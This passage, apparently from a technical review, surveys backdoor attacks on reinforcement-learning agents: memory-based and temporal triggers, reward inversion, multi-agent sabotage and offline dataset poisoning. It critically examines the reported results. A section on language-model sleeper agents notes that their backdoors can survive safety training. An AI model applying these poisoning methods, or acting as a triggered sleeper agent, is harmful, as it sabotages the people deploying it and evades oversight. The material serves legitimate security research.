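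TrojanentRL did much worse, with success rates between 23% and 31% in three of the six games. In Breakout, which has four actions, its 29.9% is little better than chance. TrojanentRL rivals TrojDRL in tests by Vyas and colleagues, as they claim, but their version of TrojDRL succeeded only 26.9% of the time in Breakout, far below the near-perfect rates that both Kiourti and colleagues and Rathbun and colleagues had found in that game. Matching such a weak baseline is little evidence that the attack is effective.

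The trigger still greatly reduced the returns of TrojanentRL's agents in those three games, including by 77.9% in Space Invaders. The agents seem to have played badly without consistently choosing the target action, which is closer to an untargeted attack. The white patch might also disturb a clean agent, but Vyas and colleagues report no test of this.

### Do these attacks need less access?

Vyas and colleagues say that both attacks need far less access than attacks during training. For TrojanentRL, this is true only of the attacker's initial access. Once the victim installs the malicious buffer, the buffer can change the same observations and rewards that SleeperNets changes, and Vyas and colleagues themselves list TrojanentRL as modifying states, actions and rewards in their comparison. They also describe earlier attacks as needing full access to the training code, which is wrong for TrojDRL's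 weak attacker, who only tampers with the environment.

InfrectroRL's attacker needs no data, simulator or training run, but must be able to read and rewrite every weight in the finished network. Kiourti and colleagues did not give even their strong attacker this access. It may be easy to get when agents are shared as public files. *Angel or Demon* lists hosting services, people who repackage models and the original provider as parties who could tamper with a trained agent, and notes that tampering often takes fewer resources than training a backdoored agent from scratch. But the victim has to download the altered copy, and anyone who compares it with the original file will see that they differ.

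In Daze, the attacker has no access to rewards but controls what every action does. The attacker can have this control only if the victim trusts the simulator. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, where people can inspect the code, though they warn that inspection can miss problems.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker less control than any of the attacks above. The victim downloads a ready-made opponent to train against in a two-player game, and the opponent makes only legal moves. Its trigger is to stand still for four steps, which it does occasionally. If the victim responds with the attacker's chosen moves, the opponent starts to lose on purpose, so the victim earns genuine rewards for its response.

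When the trigger had a 3% chance of starting during normal play, the attack's success rate ranged from 31.4% for one agent in Pong to 91.3% for one in Boxing. Agents with a memory were easier to attack in every game. The attack also lowered one Pong agent's return without the trigger from 18.9 to 15.3. The opponent must also keep track of its score and switch between strategies, which Liu and colleagues admit is slightly more than a plain neural network can do. The victim would therefore have to run some of the attacker's code along with the network.

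*When the World Lies* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts only a pretrained world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. The victim then uses that model to train a new controller on clean data. *Adversarial backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) describes an attack that flips individual bits in the computer's memory while the agent is running. The training and the saved model can both be clean, but the attacker needs a way to disturb the memory of the machine that runs the agent.

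## Can a backdoor outlast its trigger or wait for a sequence of events?

A backdoor can outlast its trigger or wait for a sequence of events, as long as the agent has some kind of memory. In most of the attacks described so far, the agent goes back to normal as soon as the trigger disappears. But in 2019, Yang and colleagues trained an agent that, after seeing a trigger for a single time step, headed for a different destination for the rest of the episode. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, spread the trigger over several observations so that no single one would look suspicious.

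### One network, two destinations

In the 2019 experiments, the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, starting at the bottom. The victim wants it to reach a square at the top right, and the attacker wants it to reach one at the top left. The holes move in every episode and the agent sees only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it, so it has to remember where it has been. The trigger is a coloured patch that appears in this view for one step.

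The agent's memory is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. This is a kind of recurrent network, meaning one that passes information from each time step to the next. It updates its memory as follows:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the memory at step $t$ and $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new information. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new information to add. Suppose the trigger writes a 1 into one memory cell and nothing is added to it later. After 50 steps, the cell holds about 0.6 if the forget gate stays at 0.99, but only about 0.005 if it stays at 0.9. A network that learns to keep the gate near 1 for that cell can therefore retain the trigger's signal long after the trigger disappears.

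Yang and colleagues taught the agent this by training it in two versions of the task. In the normal version, it earned 1 for reaching the victim's square and −1 for falling into a hole or going to the wrong square. In the poisoned version, the patch appeared at a random step, and from then on the attacker's square was the right one. Because the agent could no longer see the patch afterward, it could do well in both versions only by remembering whether the patch had appeared.

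Neural networks tend to forget one task while learning another, so the attacker also balanced the two versions. At the start of each episode, the chance of choosing the poisoned version was

$$0.5 - (P_{\text{poisoned}} - P_{\text{normal}})$$

where each $P$ is the agent's latest performance in that version. With scores of 0.6 in the poisoned version and 0.9 in the normal one, the next episode would be poisoned with a probability of 0.8. When the scores were equal, half of all episodes were poisoned. The patch was on view for only one step in each, but this is still far heavier interference than TrojDRL's, and it requires an attacker who runs the training.

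### How well the switch worked

Yang and colleagues compared one clean agent with one backdoored agent, both trained on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes. On such grids without the trigger, the success rates were 94.8% and 93.4%. The paper attributes both figures to the backdoored agent, so it is unclear which agent did better, but the gap is small either way. The differences were larger on grids of other sizes:

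| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
| 11 × 11 | 11 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 90.6 |
| 15 × 15 | 15 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| 19 × 19 | 19 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 99.4 |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 99.3 |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

*Percentage of 1,000 trials in which the agent reached the correct square, which is the attacker's square after a trigger and the victim's otherwise.*

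On the smallest grid, the agent ignored the trigger or fell into a hole almost half the time. The researchers suggest this happened because its memory had not yet settled when the trigger appeared. On the largest grids, the agent nearly always reached the attacker's square after a trigger, but without one it failed much more often than the clean agent.

Accidental activation probably explains many of these failures. On an empty 23-by-23 grid, the backdoored agent walked to the attacker's square in all 1,000 trials although no patch had appeared, but without holes the trials were identical, so they amount to one observation. If the agent also did this on large grids with holes, the last column overstates the attack's success, because some of those trials would have ended at the attacker's square even without the patch. The paper gives no count of such cases.

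The researchers suggest that an attacker could train on more varied grids or penalise accidental activations. They expect that a penalty that makes the agent slower to react to false triggers will also make it miss some real ones.

### Where the agent keeps the switch

To find out how the agent remembered the trigger, Yang and colleagues recorded the LSTM's internal values over 350 runs with the patch and 350 without. Some values didn't react to the patch, and some jumped and soon returned to normal. Others shifted and stayed shifted, but only in the backdoored agent. When the researchers changed these values by hand, the agent switched destination but still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that a few memory cells held the agent's goal, separately from its ability to navigate.

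The same kind of cell explains the accident on the empty grid. Its value drifted out of the normal range between steps 23 and 30, apparently because of an unfamiliar sequence of ordinary observations, and the agent turned towards the attacker's square. The researchers also saw a triggered agent lose the shifted value and go back to the victim's goal.

A victim could in principle watch for such shifts and reset the memory. But a clean agent may also need to remember something for a long time, such as during a long U-turn around an obstacle, so a lasting shift doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

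The paper also describes two extensions that it didn't test. A second trigger could switch the agent back to normal, or the agent could wait until a later, more important decision before changing its behaviour. This delay would make it hard for an investigator to connect the failure with its cause.

### A trigger made of several readings

Yu and colleagues objected that a permanent change in behaviour is easy to notice, so they designed a backdoor that lasts for a set number of steps and has a less visible trigger. In their scenario, the victim is a cloud provider that has outsourced the training of an agent to assign incoming jobs to machines. After deployment, the attacker can pose as a customer and submit a series of jobs that forms the trigger.

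The trigger is a rule about how readings change over time. Each part of the rule compares two readings:

$$f(d_i, d_j) \sim c$$

Here $f$ is an arithmetic operation such as subtraction, $\sim$ is a comparison such as "less than", and $c$ is a constant. The attacker joins these parts with "and", "or" or "if–then–else". A simple example is

$$(d_1 - d_2 < 20) \;\wedge\; (d_3 - d_2 > 10)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The readings 50, 40 and 55 satisfy this rule, because the differences are 10 and 15. The readings 50, 40 and 45 don't, because the second difference is only 5.

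A rule that loose would constantly be triggered by accident, and the triggers in the experiments were much narrower. One requires a fall of 2.6 to 3, then a rise of 90 to 100, then a fall of 12 to 25, with the last reading 70 to 79 above the first. The sequence 150, 147.2, 242, 222 would qualify. The readings appear to be job lengths, which had a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20 in the simulation. Each of these four lengths would occasionally appear in ordinary traffic. A rise of at least 90 from one job to the next would happen only about once in 1,400 jobs, so a provider who monitored changes as well as lengths might notice something odd, but hardly enough to raise an alarm.

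### Rewarding bad decisions for a few steps

The victim used a deep recurrent Q-network (DQN with an LSTM added). Its rewards ran from 0 to 1 and were higher for jobs that finished quickly. In each training episode, the attacker altered the stream of jobs at random points to contain the trigger. For $L$ steps, starting with the last reading of the trigger, the attacker replaced each reward $r$ with $1 - r$, so a good assignment worth 0.9 earned 0.1 and a poor one worth 0.2 earned 0.8. The agent learned to schedule badly for $L$ steps and then recover.

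There is no target action in this attack. Yu and colleagues counted it as successful if performance fell after the trigger, which is a looser test than the usual attack success rate. They also measured persistence, meaning how closely the length of the disruption matched the planned length. They tested four triggers with ten machines and 1,000 jobs:

| Trigger | Planned duration | Success | Persistence | Benign return |
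|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 readings | 7 steps | 99.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| 4 readings, with "or" | 4 steps | 97.8 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| 5 readings, with "if–then–else" | 6 steps | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| 6 readings | 3 steps | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.4 |

*All results are percentages, averaged over five rates of job arrival. Benign return is relative to a normally trained agent.*

Overall, the success rate was 97.8% and the benign return about 97.5%. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures. The "if–then–else" trigger was the hardest to learn, and a larger LSTM helped. Longer attacks did more damage but also lowered the agent's benign return slightly more.

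The disruption ended soon after the planned number of steps. When two attacks came close together, the second did more harm because the queues from the first had not yet cleared. The researchers mostly kept triggers and attacks under ten steps because an LSTM's memory becomes unreliable over longer periods. One attack of 42 steps had a larger effect, but they gave no success rate for it.

These results show that an agent can learn to recognise a pattern over time and misbehave for a planned period. They are weaker evidence that the attack is stealthy. Yu and colleagues claim that it withstands common defences but report no tests against them. They also don't show how a clean agent performs on the same sequences of jobs, some of which may be hard to schedule.

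### Why the agent needs a memory

A policy without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone. Suppose a car with such a policy sees a trigger at step 12 and a clear road at step 30. At step 30, its network receives the same input as it would on a trip with no trigger, so it gives each action the same probability as on that trip. The car therefore can't head for the attacker's destination at step 30 if it would drive normally at that step without the trigger. The policy also can't recognise a pattern spread over four readings if it sees only the fourth.

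An agent can respond to a trigger after it has disappeared if its observations include some history. Mnih and colleagues gave DQN the last four frames of an Atari game as a single input, so a trigger that appears in one frame stays in the input for four steps. In the BehaviorGuard paper, Yu and colleagues tested a trigger that would just fit into such an input, a patch that moved clockwise through the four corners of the screen in four consecutive steps. Two earlier defences that try to reconstruct the trigger repaired less of the damage from this attack than from the ordinary backdoors in the same tests.

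The state of the environment can also record whether a multi-step trigger has been completed. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a paper on defences, divides all states into those where the trigger has been completed and those where it has not. A backdoored policy can then depend on the current state alone. This is mathematically valid, but the agent still has to tell the two kinds of state apart, which requires memory if they look the same to its sensors.

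A short trigger can also do lasting harm without any lasting change in the policy. If a trigger makes a robot fall over, the robot stays down after the trigger has gone. This may be why *BAFFLE* (2022), which attacked agents trained on fixed datasets, found that 20 consecutive triggered steps cut a hopping robot's return by 63.2%, while 20 spread across the episode cut it by 28.3%.

### Lasting control or precise control

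An action-level backdoor gives the attacker precise control, but the attacker must keep showing the trigger. One trigger can be enough for a policy-level backdoor, but Ma and colleagues point out that the attacker then can't decide how long the backdoor stays active or which action the agent takes at each step.

The temporal-pattern attack's disruptions lasted almost exactly as long as planned, which weakens the point about duration. The attacker still has to set the duration before training, though, and can't choose the agent's individual actions. A trigger that switches the backdoor off would let the attacker decide the duration later, if it could be made reliable.

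A policy-level backdoor needs memory only if it has to outlast its trigger, though Ma and colleagues consider memory necessary. A car without memory could follow a whole alternative route as long as a sticker on its camera kept the trigger in view. Their claim that the attacker needs control of the training is better supported, at least for the two attacks described here, because the attacker ran the training in both.

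### Two meanings of "sleeper agent"

In reinforcement learning, a sleeper agent is any agent with a backdoor, however long the backdoor stays active. SleeperNets, for example, plants an action-level backdoor that stops affecting the agent's choices when the trigger disappears.

In language-model research, "sleeper agents" usually refers to models that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained with backdoors in 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves normally when the year is 2023 and dangerously when it is 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive standard safety training, and training against the bad behaviour sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers. Anthropic then found that simple detectors applied to a model's internal activations could almost perfectly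 separate prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't. Removing a backdoor has proved harder. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% by training the model on examples of harmless coding work, but reinforcement learning afterwards did not reduce it further.

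## How are backdoors planted in systems of several agents?

In a system of several agents, the agents observe one another, so an attacker can trigger a backdoor by moving one of them. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) showed this in two-player games, where the victim's winning rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points when the opponent stood still for a moment. Later attacks targeted cooperative teams. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in one of eight units in StarCraft battles, which cut the team's winning rate from over 95% to under 5% with two of the three algorithms they tested.

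### Teaching an agent to lose

In BACKDOORL, the user outsources training or downloads a finished agent, so the attacker controls the training completely. The user can spot suspicious code but can't find a backdoor in a network's weights.

The attacker starts with two policies, one that plays to win and one that loses as fast as it can. Speed matters because the victim has to keep losing after the trigger has gone, and it can only do so while it remembers the trigger. Wang and colleagues used an LSTM for this memory, which they note fades and lasts for hundreds of steps at most.

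Doing nothing is an obvious way to lose, but it can be slow. In a race between two four-legged robots, for example, a motionless robot blocks its opponent's path. Wang and colleagues therefore fixed the opponent's policy and trained the losing agent to maximise

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(c - R_t\right)$$

Here $R_t$ is the game's normal reward and $c$ is a negative constant. Subtracting $R_t$ rewards the agent for losing, and $c$ penalizes it for every step it stays in the game. The trained agents lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than agents that did nothing.

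An if-statement could join the two policies, but a user who read the code would find it. Wang and colleagues used one only to produce demonstrations. The hard-coded agent switched to losing in games where the opponent performed the trigger, and played normally in the others. They then trained a single LSTM to copy the recorded actions by behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. The recordings didn't include the variable that marked the trigger, so the network had to detect the trigger from the opponent's movements.

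Copying recorded actions is supervised learning, so this last step resembles planting a backdoor in an image classifier. The attacker doesn't have to make the bad actions more rewarding than the good ones, which was the main difficulty for TrojDRL and its successors.

### How often the victim lost

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on simulated robots, four-legged "ants" or two-legged humanoids. In Run to Goal, each robot tries to reach a finish line behind the other. In You Shall Not Pass, one robot tries to run past a blocker. In Sumo, a robot wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls.

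| Game | Wins: clean agent | Wins: no trigger | Wins: trigger | Losses: no trigger | Losses: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0 | 49.9 | 23.8 | 45.0 | 73.8 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4 | 47.1 | 9.9 | 52.2 | 20.8 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5 | 49.9 | 17.0 | 50.1 | 83.0 |
| Sumo | 35.5 | 28.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 34.4 |

*Percentage of games. The last four columns are for the backdoored agent, and the remaining games were ties.*

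The drop of "17% to 37%" in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. In the humanoid race, the fall from 47.1% to 9.9% is a relative drop of 79%.

The trigger didn't always help the opponent win. In the humanoid race, the opponent won 52.2% of games without the trigger and only 20.8% with it, because 69.3% of the triggered games were ties. Wang and colleagues write that the victim's losing rate rose by between 4% and 33%, which is true only of the other three games. In Sumo, the backdoored agent won about seven percentage points less often than a clean one without the trigger, so a user with a clean agent for comparison might notice the difference.

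Wang and colleagues don't report how a clean agent performs against an opponent that stands still. In a race, an opponent that stands still should be easier to beat, so the trigger alone is unlikely to explain the victim's collapse there. It may explain some of the extra ties in Sumo, where a bout without contact counts as a tie.

A short trigger or light poisoning had much less effect. In the ant race, the victim won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger but only 5.0% after a 100-step one. It won 44.2% at a poisoning rate of 10% and 26.0% at 40%. These poisoning rates are far above TrojDRL's 0.025%, although they seem to count whole demonstrations rather than single steps. The design is still used as a test case, and *Plan2Cleanse* modelled its multi-step triggers on it in 2026.

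### An opponent that plants the backdoor itself

SCAB, an attack by Liu and colleagues, also needs a policy that loses on purpose. A downloaded practice opponent uses this policy to reward the victim for responding to the trigger with the attacker's chosen moves. Once the opponent has given away a set amount of reward, it goes back to playing to win.

The opponent cannot directly observe the victim's moves, so a separate network infers them from changes on the screen, with an accuracy above 99.5%. Liu and colleagues trained the losing policy against players that tried to keep their own scores low, so it would lose even to a weak victim. In Boxing, the losing policy stops punching and moves its head into the victim's fist. In Surround, a game in which players must avoid walls, it steers into the nearest one.

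In Boxing, the victim responded to the trigger 91.3% of the time, close to the 93.6% that BACKDOORL achieved in the same game. The victim rarely responded this way without a trigger. In Surround, it performed the chosen sequence 0.7% of the time against a normal opponent and 83.2% of the time after a trigger.

The damage depends on how often the opponent uses the trigger. A Boxing agent with a memory averaged 82.6 points against an opponent that never used it. The average fell to 75.1 when the opponent spent 5% of its steps on the trigger, and to 13.1 at 30%.

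The 3% data corruption that Liu and colleagues report is only the chance of starting a trigger at each step of normal play. Each trigger lasts four steps, so triggers alone could take up about a tenth of the training steps, and the deliberate losing takes up more.

Liu and colleagues also tried training a network to pick the best moments for the trigger during the victim's training. The victim responded more than 80% of the time in training, but only 12% to 26% of the time in later Pong games, compared with 31% to 48% when the timing had been random. They concluded that the network had chosen moments when the victim could make the requested moves without harming itself. The victim never learned to make those moves when they would hurt it, which an attacker needs it to do.

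When the supplied agent is a teammate, losing on purpose does not reward the victim, so the supplied agent instead plays badly whenever the victim ignores the trigger. In a four-player volleyball version of Pong, the victim responded to the trigger 41.7% of the time. The victim's return fell from 10.0 to 3.3 when the teammate spent 30% of its steps on the trigger. A clean agent's return also fell, from 12.1 to 10.4, so a small part of the victim's drop came from its teammate being idle.

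### How a team learns from one reward

Most research on cooperative backdoors uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which a team of units fights an enemy team. A separate agent controls each unit on the team and sees only what is near that unit. The team shares a single reward for damaging and killing enemies, so the training algorithm has to estimate how much each agent contributed.

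Value decomposition is one way to do this. The algorithm learns a value for the team's joint action, $Q_{tot}$, and builds it from a separate value $Q_i$ for each agent. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) simply add them up:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i$$

Suppose shooting is worth 3 to one unit and retreating 1, while shooting is worth 2 to another and retreating 4. The best joint action has a value of 3 + 4 = 7, and the units find it by each choosing its own best action. QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network that can weight the agents differently from one situation to the next. It keeps the condition that $Q_{tot}$ never falls when one agent's value rises:

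$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The algorithm uses information about the whole battlefield during training, but afterwards each agent can act on its own observations.

A shared reward makes poisoning harder. VDN gives all the agents' values equal weight in the total, so training corrects an error in the total by adjusting each value by the same amount. If an attacker raises the team's reward to reinforce one agent's bad action, the algorithm also credits the teammates for whatever they were doing at the time.

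### MARNet: a backdoor in every agent

Chen, Zheng and Gong (2022) designed MARNet, an early backdoor attack on cooperative teams. The attacker first adds a trigger to the environment, which can be something that never occurs in normal play or something that could occur naturally. Only some of the agents may be able to see it.

The attacker then replaces the action of each agent that sees the trigger with the worst available one, as ranked by an expert model trained beforehand. Finally, the attacker changes the team's reward to make those bad actions look good, while limiting the effect on agents that did not see the trigger.

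Chen, Zheng and Gong tested MARNet on three multi-agent algorithms (VDN, QMIX and the actor-critic algorithm COMA) in StarCraft and a predator–prey game. They reported that it reduced the team's performance by nearly 100%, and that attacks designed for single agents seldom succeeded against teams. Ma and colleagues have since applied UNIDOOR to multi-agent tasks.

MARNet's figure is less surprising because the attacker poisons the training of the whole team, and every agent that sees the trigger misbehaves. Fang and colleagues object that poisoning the whole team takes a lot of resources and is hard to hide.

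### Setting off the teammates

*Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2022) also plants backdoors in the teammates but uses one agent's actions as the trigger. The attacker can change actions and rewards during training, but not observations. A teammate may not be able to see the agent when it performs the trigger, which makes the attack harder.

To find good moments, Chen and colleagues measured how unusual the teammates' observations became. They gave one network random weights and left it fixed, then trained a second network to produce the same outputs on observations from normal games. The two networks agree on familiar observations and tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones. The attacker uses the size of the disagreement, $r^{obs}$, to train a policy that decides when to perform the trigger:

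$$r_t^{tri} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \ne i} r^{obs}(o_{k,t+1}) \;-\; \alpha\, d_t$$

The first term is the average disagreement over the teammates' next observations. $N$ is the size of the team, $i$ is the triggering agent, and $d_t$ is 1 if that agent performs the trigger and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\alpha$ discourages the agent from triggering too often. Chen and colleagues report that a few trigger actions were enough to disrupt the team.

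The triggering agent also needs an outside signal, such as a message or a timer, that marks when an attack may begin. Without one, it would sabotage every game and the user would never deploy the team. The researchers later published work on the same problem in a security journal, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026).

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack In Decentralized Reinforcement Learning With Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes an attack that divides the backdoor among several malicious agents. Each agent hides one component in a policy it shares with the others. A benign agent that learns from all of these policies acquires the complete backdoor.

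### One traitor in the team

Three other attacks put the backdoor in a single agent. The first was One4All (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), in which the backdoored agent takes a specified harmful action when a distance condition is met. In the BehaviorGuard paper, Yu and colleagues describe One4All as two techniques that tamper with one agent's observations or rewards.

Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that such attacks do not account for how strongly teammates influence one another. A team may adapt to one agent's bad behaviour and limit the damage, but a backdoored agent could also use its influence to mislead the others. BLAST extends their attack.

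In both attacks, the attacker starts with a fully trained team and retrains one agent while the others stay frozen. This avoids the shared-reward problem because the false rewards reach only one network. The attacker may be a member of the group who supplies one of its agents, or a contractor who trains the team.

The trigger is a short sequence of movements by an enemy unit, spread over several observations like the temporal triggers used against single agents. In the 2024 attack, the enemy unit stands east of the backdoored unit and steps west, east, west and east again. The horizontal distance between them must alternate between about 8.9 and 6.2, within a margin of 0.1, and the vertical distance must stay close to zero. Because these distances depend on both units' positions, the backdoored unit presumably has to stay nearly still too, so the attacker can't be sure of completing the trigger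 at any given moment.

A person playing on the enemy side could make these moves without access to the agents' software. The backdoored agent then misbehaves for a set period (20 steps in the 2024 experiments).

### Rewarding an agent for harming its teammates

During those 20 steps of a poisoned training game, the attacker replaces the backdoored agent's reward with a mixture of two terms:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r_t^{e} + \lambda\, r_t^{I}$$

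The first term inverts the team's reward, $r_t^{e} = R_{max} + R_{min} - R_t$, so the agent gets a higher reward when the team does badly. If rewards ran from 0 to 10, a reward of 9 would become 1.

The second term, $r_t^{I}$, counts the teammates whose next action changes because of what the backdoored agent did. To calculate it, the attacker runs the simulator forward one step with the agent's normal action and records what the teammates do next. The attacker then rewinds the simulator, repeats the step with the agent's new action, and counts the teammates who act differently. Finally, the attacker rescales this count to the same range as the first term.

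The method requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Chen and colleagues had rejected rewinding for their own attack because it makes simulation much more complicated and may be impossible in a real environment.

Fang and colleagues kept the second term in BLAST and replaced the first. They searched recorded games for the moment with the lowest team reward and saved what each agent observed immediately afterwards. The backdoored agent then earns more the closer its teammates' next observations come to those saved ones:

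$$r_t^{FS} = -\sum_{i \ne k} \left\| \hat{o}_{i,t+1} - o_i^{fail} \right\|$$

Here $k$ is the backdoored agent, $\hat{o}_{i,t+1}$ is what teammate $i$ observes after the malicious action, and $o_i^{fail}$ is the saved observation of failure. The attacker in effect rewards the agent for leading its teammates into a known bad situation.

### Results in StarCraft

Without an attack, the eight-marine teams won 95.6% of games with VDN and 96.8% with QMIX. The 2024 attack reduced these rates to about 8% and 9% after a trigger, relative drops of 91.6% and 90.7%. Without a trigger, the backdoored teams won about 92% and 93% of games.

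Fang and colleagues tested BLAST on the same map and two others, and added MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams:

| Team | Algorithm | Clean team | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines | VDN | 95.6 | 93.7 | 3.1 |
| 8 marines | QMIX | 96.8 | 93.5 | 4.6 |
| 8 marines | MAPPO | 97.5 | 91.6 | 18.4 |
| 3 marines | VDN | 97.4 | 95.5 | 0 |
| 3 marines | QMIX | 98.3 | 95.2 | 0 |
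| 3 marines | MAPPO | 97.5 | 94.1 | 13.2 |
| 5 mixed units | VDN | 95.1 | 93.6 | 4.3 |
| 5 mixed units | QMIX | 95.9 | 92.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 mixed units | MAPPO | 97.9 | 90.8 | 16.7 |

*Percentage of games won.*

The trigger moves themselves probably don't cause these defeats, because an enemy unit that walks back and forth isn't shooting, which should make the battle easier for the team.

MAPPO teams were somewhat harder to defeat, and their normal win rate fell more, by up to seven points. BLAST's improvement on the 2024 attack is small by comparison. VDN teams won 3.1% of games under BLAST, down from about 8% under the earlier attack. The table of BLAST's results doesn't show the spread between training runs, so part of that gap could be due to chance.

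These attacks have no target action, and both papers define attack success rate as the relative fall in winning rate. Their figures therefore aren't comparable with those of TrojDRL or SleeperNets.

### The traitor's play or its teammates' reactions?

Both groups varied $\lambda$ to find out which part of the reward mattered. At $\lambda = 0$ the backdoored agent earns its reward only for making the team fail, and at $\lambda = 1$ only for changing what its teammates do next.

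| Reward during the attack | 2024 attack, VDN | 2024 attack, QMIX | BLAST, VDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team failure only ($\lambda = 0$) | 79.1 | 69.0 | 84.4 |
| Teammates' next actions only ($\lambda = 1$) | 13.2 | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| Equal mixture ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 91.6 | 90.7 | 96.7 |

*Relative fall in the eight-marine team's winning rate after a trigger, in per cent.*

Rewarding the backdoored agent only for changing its teammates' next actions does little harm, presumably because many of the changes don't matter. Combining this reward with one for the team's failure makes the attack noticeably stronger. In the 2024 attack with VDN, the team won about 20% of games when the agent was rewarded only for the team's failure, and about 8% when it was rewarded for both.

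The first row may include harm that the agent causes through its teammates, for example by misleading them, as well as harm it does alone. An agent rewarded for the team's failure can learn any way of causing it, and BLAST's failure term depends directly on where the teammates end up. The comparison shows which training signal works better, but it can't separate the two sources of harm.

The recorded games give more direct evidence of how the teammates contributed to the defeat. In one QMIX game, Yu and colleagues saw the backdoored unit leave the fight but stay within sight of the others. Two teammates moved to worse positions or stopped shooting, and the enemy attacked the units that remained. The team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time, and all its units died. The teammates had no backdoor, so any change in their behaviour was a reaction to the altered battle.

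It is still unclear how many defeats these reactions caused, because there is no comparison with a team in which one unit disappears for the same 20 steps. A team of three marines loses a third of its firepower when one walks away, and that alone might explain why it never won with VDN or QMIX. A team of eight loses only an eighth, yet it won fewer than 5% of its games with the same algorithms. The reactions probably matter more in the larger team, though losing a single unit could still decide a close battle.

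Fang and colleagues also ran BLAST in Pursuit, where eight agents try to surround ten moving targets and each agent's own reward is visible. During the attack, all seven clean agents earned lower rewards than in the same game without a trigger. But surrounding a target takes several agents, so an absent partner would lower the others' rewards even if their behavior didn't change. Most of the agents also didn't recover quickly after the attack ended. Fang and colleagues say this is because the backdoored agent had led some of them to bad positions, and they needed time to return.

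## Do backdoors reach agents trained on fixed datasets or under safety constraints?

Attackers can plant backdoors in both kinds of agent. *BAFFLE*, posted in 2022 by Gong, Yang and colleagues, altered a tenth of the records in public robot datasets. Agents trained on the altered data lost more than half their return on average when a trigger appeared for 20 time steps. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents that mostly stayed within a safety limit until they saw a trigger, then broke the limit while still completing their task.

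### Training without exploration

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a dataset of transitions that other agents or people collected. It never acts in its environment during training. Developers use this method where trial and error would be slow or dangerous, as in driving and robotics, and many download their data from public collections such as D4RL.

When an agent trains on a fixed dataset, an attacker only has to publish bad data, and needs no access to the victim's simulator or training records. The attacker can write a bad action straight into the data instead of waiting for the agent to try it, and the agent can't test that action and find out that the reward is false. But the victim chooses the algorithm, and the attacker gets no feedback and can't adjust the poisoning during training.

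### How BAFFLE poisons a dataset

Gong and colleagues wanted the agent to perform as badly as possible after the trigger, so they needed bad actions to put in the data. The dataset was a poor source of these, because reasonably competent policies usually collect such data and even their low-reward actions may be sensible. The researchers instead trained a second policy on the same dataset to minimise its return. In Hopper, this policy scored 252, while the best normal agent scored 3,559. This method suits offline training because the data cover many situations. An online agent rewarded for failing would fall over at once, so it would never learn how to fail from other situations.

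The attacker then picks records at random and replaces each one:

$$(s,\, a,\, r) \;\rightarrow\; (\delta(s),\, a_w,\, r_h)$$

Here $\delta(s)$ is again the triggered state, $a_w$ is the action that the bad policy would take in $s$, and $r_h$ is a reward higher than 75% of those in the dataset. This reward is within the normal range, so the range check that defeats SleeperNets would not flag it. The attacker also leaves the rest of the trajectory unchanged, so the bad action appears to lead wherever the original, sensible action led. Q-Incept later exploited the same effect deliberately.

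For the three simulated robots, the trigger set three velocity readings to their median values. In Carla-Lane, a driving task, it was a small white patch on the camera image. The researchers trained agents on the poisoned data with nine offline algorithms:

| Task | Return lost, no trigger | Return lost, 20-step trigger | Triggered return regained by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6 | 63.2 | 3.4 |
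| Half Cheetah | 0.3 | 53.9 | 8.1 |
| Walker2D | 3.0 | 64.7 | −0.9 |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7 | 47.4 | 1.2 |

*Average percentages over nine algorithms, with 10% of the dataset poisoned. The fine-tuning test showed the trigger once every 20 steps.*

The trigger did little harm by itself. When it appeared every 20 steps, clean agents lost 3.3% of their return and poisoned agents 27.4%.

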